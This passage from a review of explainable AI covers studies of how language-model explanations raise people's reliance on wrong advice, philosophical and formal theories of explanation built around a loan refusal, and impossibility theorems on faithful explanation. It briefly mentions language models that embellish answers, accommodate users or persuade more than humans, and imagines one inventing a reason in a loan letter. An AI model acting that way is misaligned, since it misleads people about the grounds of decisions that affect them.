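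GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so following it more often, whether it was right or wrong, should have made people slightly more accurate. It didn't, and an exploratory analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. People in every group still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but those who saw explanations seem to have become a little worse at telling good advice from bad. The propaganda style also slowed them down.

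The experiment found no significant difference in accuracy, but with 80 people for each kind of support, it could have missed a small one. It also used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. When Marusich and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write explanations from the same prompts, the three styles differed from each other in broadly similar ways, but the team did not test these explanations on people. A more accurate model could change the result even if its explanations were no better, because extra reliance does less harm when the advice is usually right.

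### Adding a conversation

The participants in this experiment couldn't ask GPT-4o questions. A conversation might help, since a loan officer could ask what information the system had about an applicant's debts or how it would treat a higher income. But a conversation could also make wrong advice harder to resist. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans over several exchanges. One expert interviewed by Meske and colleagues worried that language models try to accommodate the user and may embellish their answers.

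*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Conversations powered by a language model made this overreliance worse. Understanding a system better evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes.

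### What the reviews found

A loan officer who follows every recommendation of a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without distinguishing good advice from bad. Researchers therefore distinguish reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure it, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. They warn that trust ratings measure neither, because someone can distrust a system and still have to use it.

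The results for GPT-4o fit the earlier evidence on less fluent explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that adding explanations based on inputs or rules to an AI's prediction often doesn't make people more accurate.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Providing an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about explanations by language models.

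The review by Raees and Papangelis is newer, but it counts results instead of combining them statistically. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Explanations were only one of many kinds of intervention, and 20 of the studies used novices. A designer can't use these totals to predict whether a particular explanation will help, but they are a good reason not to assume that it will.

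### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2024) propose a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only if it lets her verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks, no explanation makes this easy. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, she might as well solve it herself or just trust the system.

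If a system claims that a maze ends at exit B and draws the path, anyone can check the claim by following the line and seeing whether it goes through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to vary how much effort checking took. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, and explanations that were easier to use reduced it more. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. These results strongly support the checking hypothesis because the researchers varied the effort deliberately.

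The hypothesis also explains why GPT-4o's explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants could check that the executive had a degree and worked 28 hours a week, but both facts were already in the table. They couldn't check whether she earned more than $108,000. The hypothesis doesn't explain why reliance rose unless one also assumes that people treat a fluent explanation as evidence even when it contains no new information.

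In a harder test, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They deliberately chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

| Support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
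|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than those given any other kind of support, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Unlike the participants in the GPT-4o experiment, they did better both when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. The checking hypothesis predicts this, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it and a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Even so, these students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

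Each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one set is probably an error. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the expert's explanations helped much less, since they concerned the same kind of question and readers should have been able to check them too. They may have been harder to follow, since students gave them lower ratings for clarity (3.70 out of 5, compared with 4.40). An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It also used LSAT questions, along with reviews that people had to classify as positive or negative, and explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

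Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

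In a second experiment, with 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Accuracy was not significantly higher with explanations, heatmaps or probabilities than with the prediction alone. Students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% of those who saw probabilities, but with groups of 20 this difference could be due to chance.

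The puzzles also contained everything needed to check the answer, so the hypothesis can explain this result only if checking took too much effort. This is plausible because a reader has to translate sentences about shapes and rotations back into pictures, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but they also used different AI models for the two tasks and say they can't isolate the cause.

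The reasoning becomes circular if researchers infer how easy an explanation is to check from whether it helped, because then no result can count against the hypothesis. They could avoid this by first measuring how long people need to judge whether an explanation is correct, and then using those times to predict which explanations will improve decisions in a new experiment. The maze studies come closest to this. The other studies fit the hypothesis reasonably well, with the two results on LSAT questions as the main exceptions.

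If the hypothesis is right, an explanation can sometimes help without being faithful. A student who reads a valid argument for answer C can see that C is correct, even if ChatGPT-5 reached it in some other way. By contrast, a loan officer who is told that an applicant's income is low can easily check the payslips and catch a typing error, but this helps only if the system really used the applicant's income. The officer can't check whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, and if the lender refuses the application, it will never find out.

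## Proposals for one general structure

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed general structures for explanation, although attributions, circuits, stated reasons and narratives look so different that they may not be the same kind of thing. Each proposal specifies the parts of an explanation and how they must be related, so the loan refusal can serve as a test case for each. The lender approves only people with a high income and either low debt or a long credit history, and the applicant has none of the three.

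### Laws, causes and patterns

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern debate in 1948, as Valentino and Freitas recount in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022). In their model, the explanans consists of particular facts and at least one universal law of nature, and the explanandum must follow from them by logic. A sample of mercury expanded because someone put it in hot water, mercury is a metal, and all metals expand when heated. Similarly, the applicant's income is low and the lender refuses everyone with a low income, so it refused her. (The lender's rule isn't a law of nature, but it does the same job in the argument.)

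Hempel thought explanations and predictions had the same logical structure, which led to a famous objection. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The lender's rule can be reversed too. If the lender refused someone with low debt, it follows that her income is low, but the refusal doesn't explain her low income.

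A deductive explanation can also include irrelevant facts. Wesley Salmon's example was a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, because the lender refuses everyone with a low income, it refuses everyone who has a low income and a surname beginning with a vowel, even though the surname doesn't affect the decision.

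For explanations based on statistical laws, Hempel required the explanans to make the outcome highly probable. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, high debt raises the chance of a refusal only from 5/8 to 3/4, so it would explain nothing by itself. In 1971, Salmon proposed that the facts need only raise the outcome's probability. High debt then helps explain a refusal, but the surname doesn't, because it makes no difference to the chance of one. But learning that the lender refused someone also raises the probability that her income is low, so the relation holds in both directions.

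By 1984, Salmon had adopted a *causal-mechanical* account, on which an explanation must cite part of the outcome's causal history or of the mechanism that underlies it. If the lender's program stops as soon as it finds a low income, the applicant's debt and credit history don't belong in the explanation, because they played no part in that run. Tracing a circuit through a neural network is an attempt at this kind of explanation. But the account includes no rule for choosing which causes to mention, and the causal history also includes the electricity that powered the lender's server.

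Philip Kitcher returned to deduction but judged many arguments together. In his *unificationist* account, the explanans is a theory, which explains a fact by deriving it in the same way as many others. Each derivation follows an *argument pattern*, a template such as "organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait P", with instructions for filling the blanks. The best explanation covers the most phenomena with the fewest premises. This account excludes the surname because the lender's rule covers the same refusals without it. It also favours explaining the decision by the income rather than the income by the decision, since the rule gives a decision for every applicant, but the income of someone with high debt and a short history can't be derived from the decision.

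The most unifying explanation of a system may be unfaithful to how the system works. For example, carrying the 1 is a single pattern that covers sums of any length, but Claude 3.5 Haiku used a different method to add 36 and 59.

Valentino and Freitas conclude that an explanation has to cite causes and also fit the case into a wider pattern. They analysed collections of written science explanations and found that most explanations mention causes or mechanisms, but definitions and statements about what kind of thing something is seemed equally important. The loan explanation needs a non-causal statement of this kind too. If the applicant earns €1,500 a month, someone has to tell her that the lender counts this as low.

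### Van Fraassen starts with the question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen analyses explanation by first dividing the why-question it answers into three parts. The *topic* is the fact to be explained, the *contrast class* is the set of alternatives to compare it with, and the *relevance relation* determines what kind of answer counts. An explanation is a true statement that stands in this relation to the topic and its alternatives.

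For the applicant, the topic is that the lender refused her. The contrast class might contain her refusal and her approval, or her refusal and her neighbour's. This part of the theory agrees with psychological evidence that people ask contrastive questions. Even if the topic and contrast class stay the same, she may need a different answer depending on the relevance relation. If she wants to know what the program used, her low income is relevant. If she wants to know why the lender has such a rule, the relevant fact may be that people on low incomes default more often.

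Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. On his account, if the applicant wanted to know how the stars had influenced her application, her date of birth could count as an explanation of the refusal. The account describes how context determines what counts as an answer, but it can't show that an answer is of the wrong kind.

### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

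Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, put causation in place of this open-ended relation and define it mathematically. Their *causal model* consists of variables and equations. For the loan, one equation is enough:

refused = low income OR (high debt AND short history)

Factors outside the model determine the applicant's income, debt and credit history. Each way of setting those factors is a *context*, so this example has eight, one for each kind of applicant. The set K contains the contexts that the person asking considers possible, and it represents what she knows.

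Roughly, a fact is a cause of the refusal if the other variables could be set so that changing the fact would prevent the refusal and leaving it alone would not. (The full definition restricts which settings are allowed.) By this test, the applicant's low income is a cause, even though a higher income alone would not have got her the loan. If her debt had been low, she would have got the loan with a high income but not with a low one. A *sufficient cause* is a cause that may also include superfluous facts.

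Suppose the applicant knows the rule but not how the lender classified her income, debt and history. The table shows how the definition applies to "your income is low".

| Condition | What it requires | Does "your income is low" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EX1 | The outcome occurs in every context in K | Yes. She knows the lender refused her, so K contains only the five kinds of applicant it refuses |
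| EX2 | The explanation is a sufficient cause of the outcome in every context in K where it is true | Yes. Low income causes the refusal in all four contexts that contain it |
| EX3 | No smaller part of the explanation meets EX2 | Yes. It has only one part |
| EX4 | The explanation is true in some context in K and false in another | Yes. In the fifth context, her income is high |

Suppose she knows the rule and that her income is low. Every context in K then contains a low income, so "your income is low" fails EX4 and is not an explanation for her. If she knows the rule and all three facts, K contains a single context and the refusal has no explanation. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because she already knows why the lender refused her. When people say "that explains it" about a fact they have just learned, the fact counts as an explanation relative to what they knew before.

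Someone who knows her income but not the rule needs to hear the rule. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. The explanation is the connection between asbestos and cancer if she already knows that he worked with asbestos, and his job if she already knows about the connection. When she doesn't know about the connection, she is uncertain about the causal model itself. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that K can represent this uncertainty too, with an extra outside variable whose value determines which model is correct.

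The four conditions don't require the explanation to be true. Suppose the lender had classified the applicant's income as high and refused her because of her debt and short history. "Your income is low" would still meet all four conditions, because they depend only on what she considers possible. Halpern and Pearl note that it is easy to add a requirement that the explanation be true. But a faithful explanation also needs equations that match the lender's real system, and with a neural network, finding those equations takes most of the effort.

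The definition also depends on which variables the modeler includes. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. If the model includes a faulty picture tube but no other possible fault, the missing picture may have no complete explanation. Adding a variable for "the other fault" creates one. They compare this to introducing gods to explain mysterious events, or naming a cluster of symptoms and using the name as a diagnosis. A lender could do the same by telling an applicant that her "risk grade" was too low. If the grade is only a name for whatever made the network refuse her, the explanation could be formally correct but useless to her.

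### Partial explanations and a later revision

Many ordinary explanations don't fully meet these conditions. Halpern and Pearl's example is Victoria, who has a tan because she went to the Canary Islands. This explanation fails EX2, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have got her tan at a salon. They call it a *partial explanation* and measure its *goodness* by the probability that it is a sufficient cause of the outcome, given that it is true. If there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, given that she went there and came back with a tan, the goodness is 0.9.

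A poor explanation can still have high goodness. For example, if someone is almost certain that a forest contained oxygen, "there was oxygen" has very high goodness as a partial explanation of a fire. Gärdenfors therefore measures *explanatory power* by how probable the explanation would have made the outcome before anyone observed it. In the loan case, low income has more explanatory power than high debt because it makes refusal certain, while high debt makes it only 75% likely.

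Halpern revised the definition in a 2016 book. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) says the new version "differs slightly" from the original, while *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), which applies the new version to AI systems, calls it "quite different". The difference is considerable in the loan case.

In the revision, a test of whether a fact is a cause can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Low income alone is no longer a cause of the refusal, because the applicant's actual debt and history would have led to a refusal anyway. The causes are now low income together with high debt, and low income together with a short history, the same pairs of facts as in the two smallest counterfactuals.

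The revised definition of an explanation has two main conditions. First, wherever the explanation and the outcome both hold, at least one part of the explanation must belong to a cause of the outcome. Second, making the explanation true must produce the outcome in every context in K, which may now include contexts where the lender approves her. The other conditions still exclude superfluous facts, facts incompatible with the outcome, and facts the person already knows once she learns the outcome.

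For someone who knows the rule but nothing about the applicant or the decision, K contains all eight contexts. The explanations that meet every condition are then "low income" and "high debt with a short history", which are the two sufficient reasons. The same definition therefore gives both the counterfactuals, as causes, and the sufficient reasons, as explanations.

If the applicant already knows the rule and that her income is low, the only new explanation under the revision is her high debt combined with her short history. She did not know this when she heard only about her income and planned to reapply with a better-paid job.

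The revision measures partial explanations with two numbers, one for each main condition. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely. High debt is part of a cause for two of the three kinds that have high debt and are refused, and giving an applicant high debt leads to a refusal for six of the eight kinds. "Your debt is high" therefore scores 2/3 and 3/4. Unlike Shapley values, these numbers don't divide the refusal between the inputs.

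Neither version includes a foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds one by replacing causes with contrastive causes. In its example, an image classifier labels a creature "unknown". The person asking knows that the creature has eight eyes and no stinger, and the explanation is that it has seven legs.

The definition also treats people as perfect reasoners. If someone knew every setting of the lender's neural network and every figure in the application, K would contain only one context and there would be nothing left to explain. But she might still have no idea why the network refused the applicant.

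Halpern finds the same problem in mathematics. The number 4373 is the sum of two squares because it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematical facts are true in every possible model, so by the definition everyone already knows them and they can't explain anything. Halpern solves this by letting K include impossible models, such as one in which 4373 isn't prime. For the network, K could similarly include models in which the same settings compute something else. Learning what the settings actually compute would then count as an explanation.

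### Explanations as functions and as sentences

AI researchers have also tried to define explanations without a theory of causes. In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) treat an explanation as the output of a function *g* of the input *x* and the model's output *h(x)*. They call *g* *valid* if the decision can be recovered from the explanation, and *complete* if the input contains no information about the decision that is independent of the explanation. They prove that, within certain error limits, a valid *g* is also complete.

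The loan case shows how weak these properties are. Suppose *g* ignores the application and always repeats the decision, so the applicant hears "the system refused you". Anyone can recover the decision from that explanation, so *g* is valid and therefore complete. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the same answer doesn't count as an explanation because the applicant already knows it. Wolf and colleagues hope people will be able to understand the explanations, but they don't think this can be formalised.

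Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how to combine them. Their central process is the explainer:

η: X × P → Y × E

An explainer takes an input X and a set of adjustable parameters P, and produces an output Y and an explanation E. A second process adjusts the parameters during training. An explainer is post hoc if it works on a model that someone else has already trained. A post hoc explainer that doesn't use that model's parameters, such as KernelSHAP, is also model-agnostic.

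They define an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or as an interpretation that gives those sentences a meaning. One of their examples is "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". For the loan, a sentence might be "if income is low, refuse".

This lets us compare what different explanations can express. Barbiero and colleagues show that a heatmap of an image and a bar chart of input scores use the same kind of sentence, one that states only that certain pixels or inputs are relevant. If both cover the same number of items, each can be converted into the other. A language with "and" and "or" can express more. For example, it can distinguish between two lenders that use different rules but give the applicant the same Shapley shares.

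But the only relation the definition requires between the sentences and the decision is that the explainer produces both. "If the applicant changes jobs often, refuse" is a sentence in a formal language, so it counts as an explanation even if the system has no information about jobs. Barbiero and colleagues present it as an advantage that their sentences can contain any form of statement about the system. They leave a mathematical definition of "understandability" to future work.

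### Studying a program like a natural phenomenon

Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, apply a structure that James Overton derived from explanations in science. In this structure, the explanans and the explanandum each belong to one of five categories:

- *data*, such as a measurement;
- *entities*, the particular things that someone measures;
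- *kinds*, to which the entities belong;
- *models*, which describe how things of a kind behave;
- *theories*, the general principles behind the models.

This gives 25 possible forms of explanation. When students add acid to water and ask why the pH reading has fallen, the answer might be an entity (there are more hydrogen ions in the water) or a model (the formula that connects pH to their concentration).

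Tuckey and colleagues treat the AI system as the phenomenon to explain. If someone asks why an image shows a cat, the fact to explain is that the system classified it as a cat, not that it shows one. In the loan case, the applicant's file and the refusal are data, the particular program that ran is an entity, and the steps by which it applies its rules are a model.

They built two versions of the framework that answer a user's questions one at a time. One explains programs in Prolog, a language that draws conclusions from rules. Applied to the lender's rule, its answers would be that the program refused the applicant because it used the rule about low income, that it used the rule because "low income" was true, and that "low income" was true because it was a fact in the program. MYCIN's users received similar answers and were often dissatisfied with them.

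The other version explains a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A user who asks why one of its ten output neurons was active can learn about the 30 neurons that feed into it, each of which receives input from 784 more. These links are all accurate, but the framework offers little help in choosing between them. Its designers can rank the links by hand, and they propose better selection as future work. They also acknowledge that knowing a network's algorithm doesn't mean understanding its output, and they did not test the framework on users.

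### The five roles in GFGE

The newest proposal, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), presents a "General Framework for Generating Explanations" that describes how people produce explanations. It starts by distinguishing *sense-reading*, in which an analyst reads and interprets evidence about an AI system, from *sense-giving*, in which the analyst gives someone else an account of that interpretation. The recipient interprets the account using their own background knowledge, and may understand something different from what the analyst meant.

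GFGE divides the work into five roles. The table shows what fills each role when a lender uses a neural network and an applicant asks what she could change.

| Role | What it contributes | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | What the inputs mean and which can change | Where "low income" ends; that a credit history grows only with time |
| Model interpretation | A mechanism read directly from the model | Nothing, if nobody can read the network |
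| Output interpretation | The model's answers | The refusal, and the answers for altered copies of her file |
| Post hoc analysis | Any additional analysis, such as an attribution or a search | A search for the smallest changes that lead to approval |
| Aggregation | Selecting and wording the findings for the recipient | A letter that tells her which changes would be enough |

The roles can repeat or occur in another order. The analyst must also specify the question, the audience and the context, and record each claim's source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. For the claim that a high income and low debt would have led to approval, the analyst might list the search as the operation and this applicant as the scope, and note the limitation that another pair of changes would also have led to approval.

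These records can distinguish explanations that look identical. An analyst might have read the rule "we refuse everyone with a low income" from the lender's program, which is model interpretation, or fitted it to the decisions of a neural network, which is post hoc analysis. In the second case, the record should include how well the rule fits.

Aggregation must not add new claims. Suppose a language model writes the letter and adds that the applicant changed jobs too often. Before the letter could include that claim, someone would have to record it and find support for it in one of the other four roles. If a necessary source is missing, the analyst has to mark the claim as *unresolved*. These rules would catch an invented reason if someone compared the letter with the records.

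Zhong describes LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals, rule lists, argument-based systems and language-model explanations in terms of these roles. He then compares GFGE with two earlier frameworks on three further methods, and finds that GFGE requires details the other two don't. But he selected the methods and assigned the roles himself, no one else checked the assignments, and he ran no user study. He acknowledges the main limitation: "Structural fit does not establish correctness, fidelity, understanding, or usefulness."

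### Is a form that fits everything useful?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, doubt that explanation is a fixed relation between facts. They criticize the philosopher Robert Nozick, who assumed that nothing explains itself, that no two things explain each other, and that if A explains B and B explains C, then A explains C. They argue that in a long enough chain, each item may explain the next without the first explaining the last. In mathematics, two equivalent statements may each explain the other, depending on which a person learned first.

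Their main argument is that which answer counts as an explanation depends on context. "Why is that car red?" has at least five answers, which may all be true, including that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, and that red is its owner's favourite colour. The first would suit a physics lesson, and the third a workshop that was supposed to repaint the car. The facts about the car are the same in both places, so a relation that depends only on those facts can't determine which answer explains its colour.

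Besold and Uckelman also discuss a refused loan. Telling the applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" gives her a reason for the refusal, but they don't count it as an explanation because it offers no insight into how the system works. The same answer is valid and complete by Wolf and colleagues' definitions.

This suggests a pluralist objection to general structures. A form broad enough to fit every explanation will also fit bad ones, so it does little to identify the good ones. For each proposal, the table gives a poor answer that fits it.

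| Proposal | What the explanation must do | A poor answer it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Imply the outcome by means of a law | Your income is low and your surname begins with a vowel |
| Salmon (1984) | Cite part of the causal history or mechanism | Our server had electricity |
| Kitcher | Derive many outcomes from few premises | A simple rule that matches every decision but isn't how the network works |
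| Van Fraassen | Be relevant in the sense the context requires | Your date of birth, if you asked about the stars |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cite a minimal cause that the person didn't know | Your income is low, said to someone who is about to reapply |
| Wolf and colleagues | Allow the decision to be recovered | The system refused you |
| Barbiero and colleagues | Consist of sentences in a formal language | You changed jobs too often |
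| Tuckey and colleagues | Link items from the five categories | This neuron influenced the output |
| Zhong | Trace every claim to recorded evidence | An accurate letter that you can't understand |

The objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. Barbiero and colleagues' definition excludes almost nothing. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes irrelevant facts, reversed explanations and anything the applicant already knows, and if the lender has classified her income correctly, the answer it allows is a real cause of the refusal. It can be this strict because it covers only causal explanations and ignores wording and purpose. It also accommodates much of the pluralists' argument about context, because changing K changes the explanation while the four conditions stay the same. But K represents only what the person knows, so two applicants with the same knowledge would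 get the same explanations, even if one wanted to contest the refusal and the other wanted to reapply.

Defenders of a general structure can reply that its value is in showing which parts of an explanation are missing, and that it isn't meant to rank explanations. Zhong gives the example of a counterfactual whose calculation is fully documented but which has no evidence that the person could make the change. The label "counterfactual explanation" hides this gap, while GFGE has a place for the missing evidence and requires someone to mark it as unresolved. Similarly, van Fraassen's form shows that the question needs a foil, and Halpern and Pearl's shows that nobody has asked what the applicant knows.

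GFGE can reveal that an explanation is missing something only if someone has specified that it should be there. If an applicant asks what to change, for example, the lender's letter might say only that her income was too low. GFGE would show that the letter leaves out debt and credit history if the lender had already required such answers to list enough changes for approval. Without that requirement, every claim in the letter would be traceable and nothing would appear to be missing. Zhong acknowledges that the requirements must come from the setting in which GFGE is applied and that GFGE has no independent standard of completeness. To write those requirements, the lender must already know what makes an explanation good for this purpose, which is the question pluralists say general structures leave unanswered.

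The pluralists Besold and Uckelman also propose a general structure. They say that to count as an explanation in practice, a reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. These conditions are meant to apply in every context, though the answers that meet them vary. The first two rule out "the system refused you" and, for someone who wants to reapply, probably "your income is low". These two conditions are much harder to check than Halpern and Pearl's, because checking them requires knowing what the applicant plans to do.

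The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. Both accept that the right answer depends on who is asking, and both propose something that stays the same. They dispute whether the fixed part is useful, which can be tested. Zhong suggests having at least two people independently apply GFGE to unfamiliar methods, to see whether they assign the same roles. That would show whether the framework is clear. To test whether it also helps, researchers could give reviewers a set of loan letters with known omissions, ask half of the reviewers to fill in GFGE's records, and count how many omissions each group finds.

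## What has been proved impossible

Researchers have proved several theorems showing that explanations cannot have certain combinations of properties that people want. Some of these theorems concern complete accounts of what a system does, while others concern attributions or counterfactual explanations of single decisions. Each theorem's scope depends on how it defines an explanation, and is often narrower than the headline result suggests.

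### Four conditions that can't all hold

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) makes the broadest claim. It proves that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof requires a measurable version of each condition.

Suzuki and Wang measure complexity by the length of computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because one line of code can print them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program can do much better than list the results. Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces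 the output *y* from the input *x*. An environment is complex if this length is large, on average, for the right outputs.

They measure performance by *perplexity*, where lower is better. Perplexity is 1/Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gives to the right output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits.

Nobody has a good mathematical definition of interpretability, so Suzuki and Wang instead require an explanation to be short enough to read, a condition that any interpretable explanation must meet. Some long texts are easy to follow because they are repetitive, but these can be shortened without losing content.

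An explanation is completely faithful if a program chosen in advance can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the AI gives to every possible output. With these definitions, the theorem is

average of −log Q(Y | X) + average of [L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ average of C(Y | X) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for a character, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI or the case. Leaving out the small terms, the log perplexity and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the output. If the right outputs have a complexity of 1,000 bits and the AI's log perplexity is 200 bits, the explanation needs about 800 bits. A better AI would need a longer explanation.

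The proof turns the explanation into a program. Given the AI's probabilities, a standard coding method can give every output a code about as long as its log perplexity. A fixed decoding program could therefore recover the right output from an 800-bit explanation and a 200-bit code. A 700-bit explanation would reduce the total to 900 bits, which is impossible because, by definition, no program shorter than 1,000 bits can produce this output. The extra logarithm covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

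The theorem also applies to explanations of a model's internals, because the analyst can count the model's internal states as part of its output.

### How strong the bound is in practice

At 7 bits per character, an 800-bit explanation is only about 114 characters of plain English text, or one sentence.

The bound can't require much more than this for most single decisions. The complexity of an output can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the output and print it. A loan decision is a single bit, so the bound requires almost nothing of its explanation. A 500-word chatbot answer is about 20,000 bits long, and the bound never requires its explanation to be much longer than that.

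The bound is stronger when applied to a whole system, treating its answers to a huge batch of questions as a single output. If an AI could correctly answer a billion yes-or-no questions whose answers followed no pattern, a complete explanation of the AI would need about a billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so this explanation would take three months to read.

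Suzuki and Wang also point out that the settings of a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, take up 28 billion bits even when compressed to 4 bits each, and would take seven years to read. The settings are one complete explanation of the model, but their size doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. Calculation can't settle the matter, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem matters only if real tasks are complex enough, which is a hypothesis. Their evidence for it is that programs wrote text poorly until large language models arrived.

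The limit on an explanation's length matters when the right outputs are complex but predictable, like a random-looking password that is always the correct answer. An AI that gives the password has to contain it, and so does a complete explanation of that AI. If the right outputs are complex only because they are random, the AI can't predict them, and its poor log perplexity accounts for the complexity, so the explanation doesn't have to. Suzuki and Wang show that the inequality puts no limit on the explanation's length if complexity is replaced with entropy, the usual measure of randomness.

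Even a very complex environment may allow a simple model that performs well. Suzuki and Wang construct environments that take an arbitrarily long program to describe, but in which a model with a short, complete explanation performs almost as well as the best possible model. All the complexity is in a tiny adjustment to the probabilities of two outputs.

Perhaps the largest gap between the theorem and ordinary explanations is the constant *c*. It is negative, and its magnitude includes three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If the explanation is in English, this program has to interpret English, so it might be as large as a language model. The 800 bits in the example would be negligible by comparison. The program must be chosen in advance, because otherwise an analyst could hide a copy of the AI in it and "explain" the AI with a single character.

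### What a simpler model must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model *g* that imitates the original model *f*. The central result is the *complexity gap theorem*:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for some input x

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the model, and *c* is again a constant. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

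The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it rules out only perfect agreement between a network and a much simpler explanation. Suppose a lender's network follows the rule about income, debt and credit history exactly, except that it approves one particular file containing 1,000 random bits. A complete description of the network then takes about 1,000 bits more than the rule. Because the rule is much simpler than the network, by the theorem it must be wrong about something, but it is wrong only about that one file.

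A stronger result would show that simple explanations often give the wrong answer. For models whose yes-or-no answers are completely random, Rao's argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but someone could list 60% of the answers, give the same answer for all the rest, and be wrong about 20% of the time or less. A model that has learned a task isn't a random table, so we can learn little about real systems from this result.

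Rao derives a regulatory trilemma from these results: no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof measures error by the worst case, so an explanation that is wrong in one of a billion cases would count as having a large error, even though it would satisfy most regulators.

Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy, because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and also transparent enough for people to interpret their output. This would follow only if "sufficient transparency" meant an explanation that imitates the model almost perfectly. The right to an explanation in Article 86 requires even less, since it covers only the system's role and the main elements of a decision.

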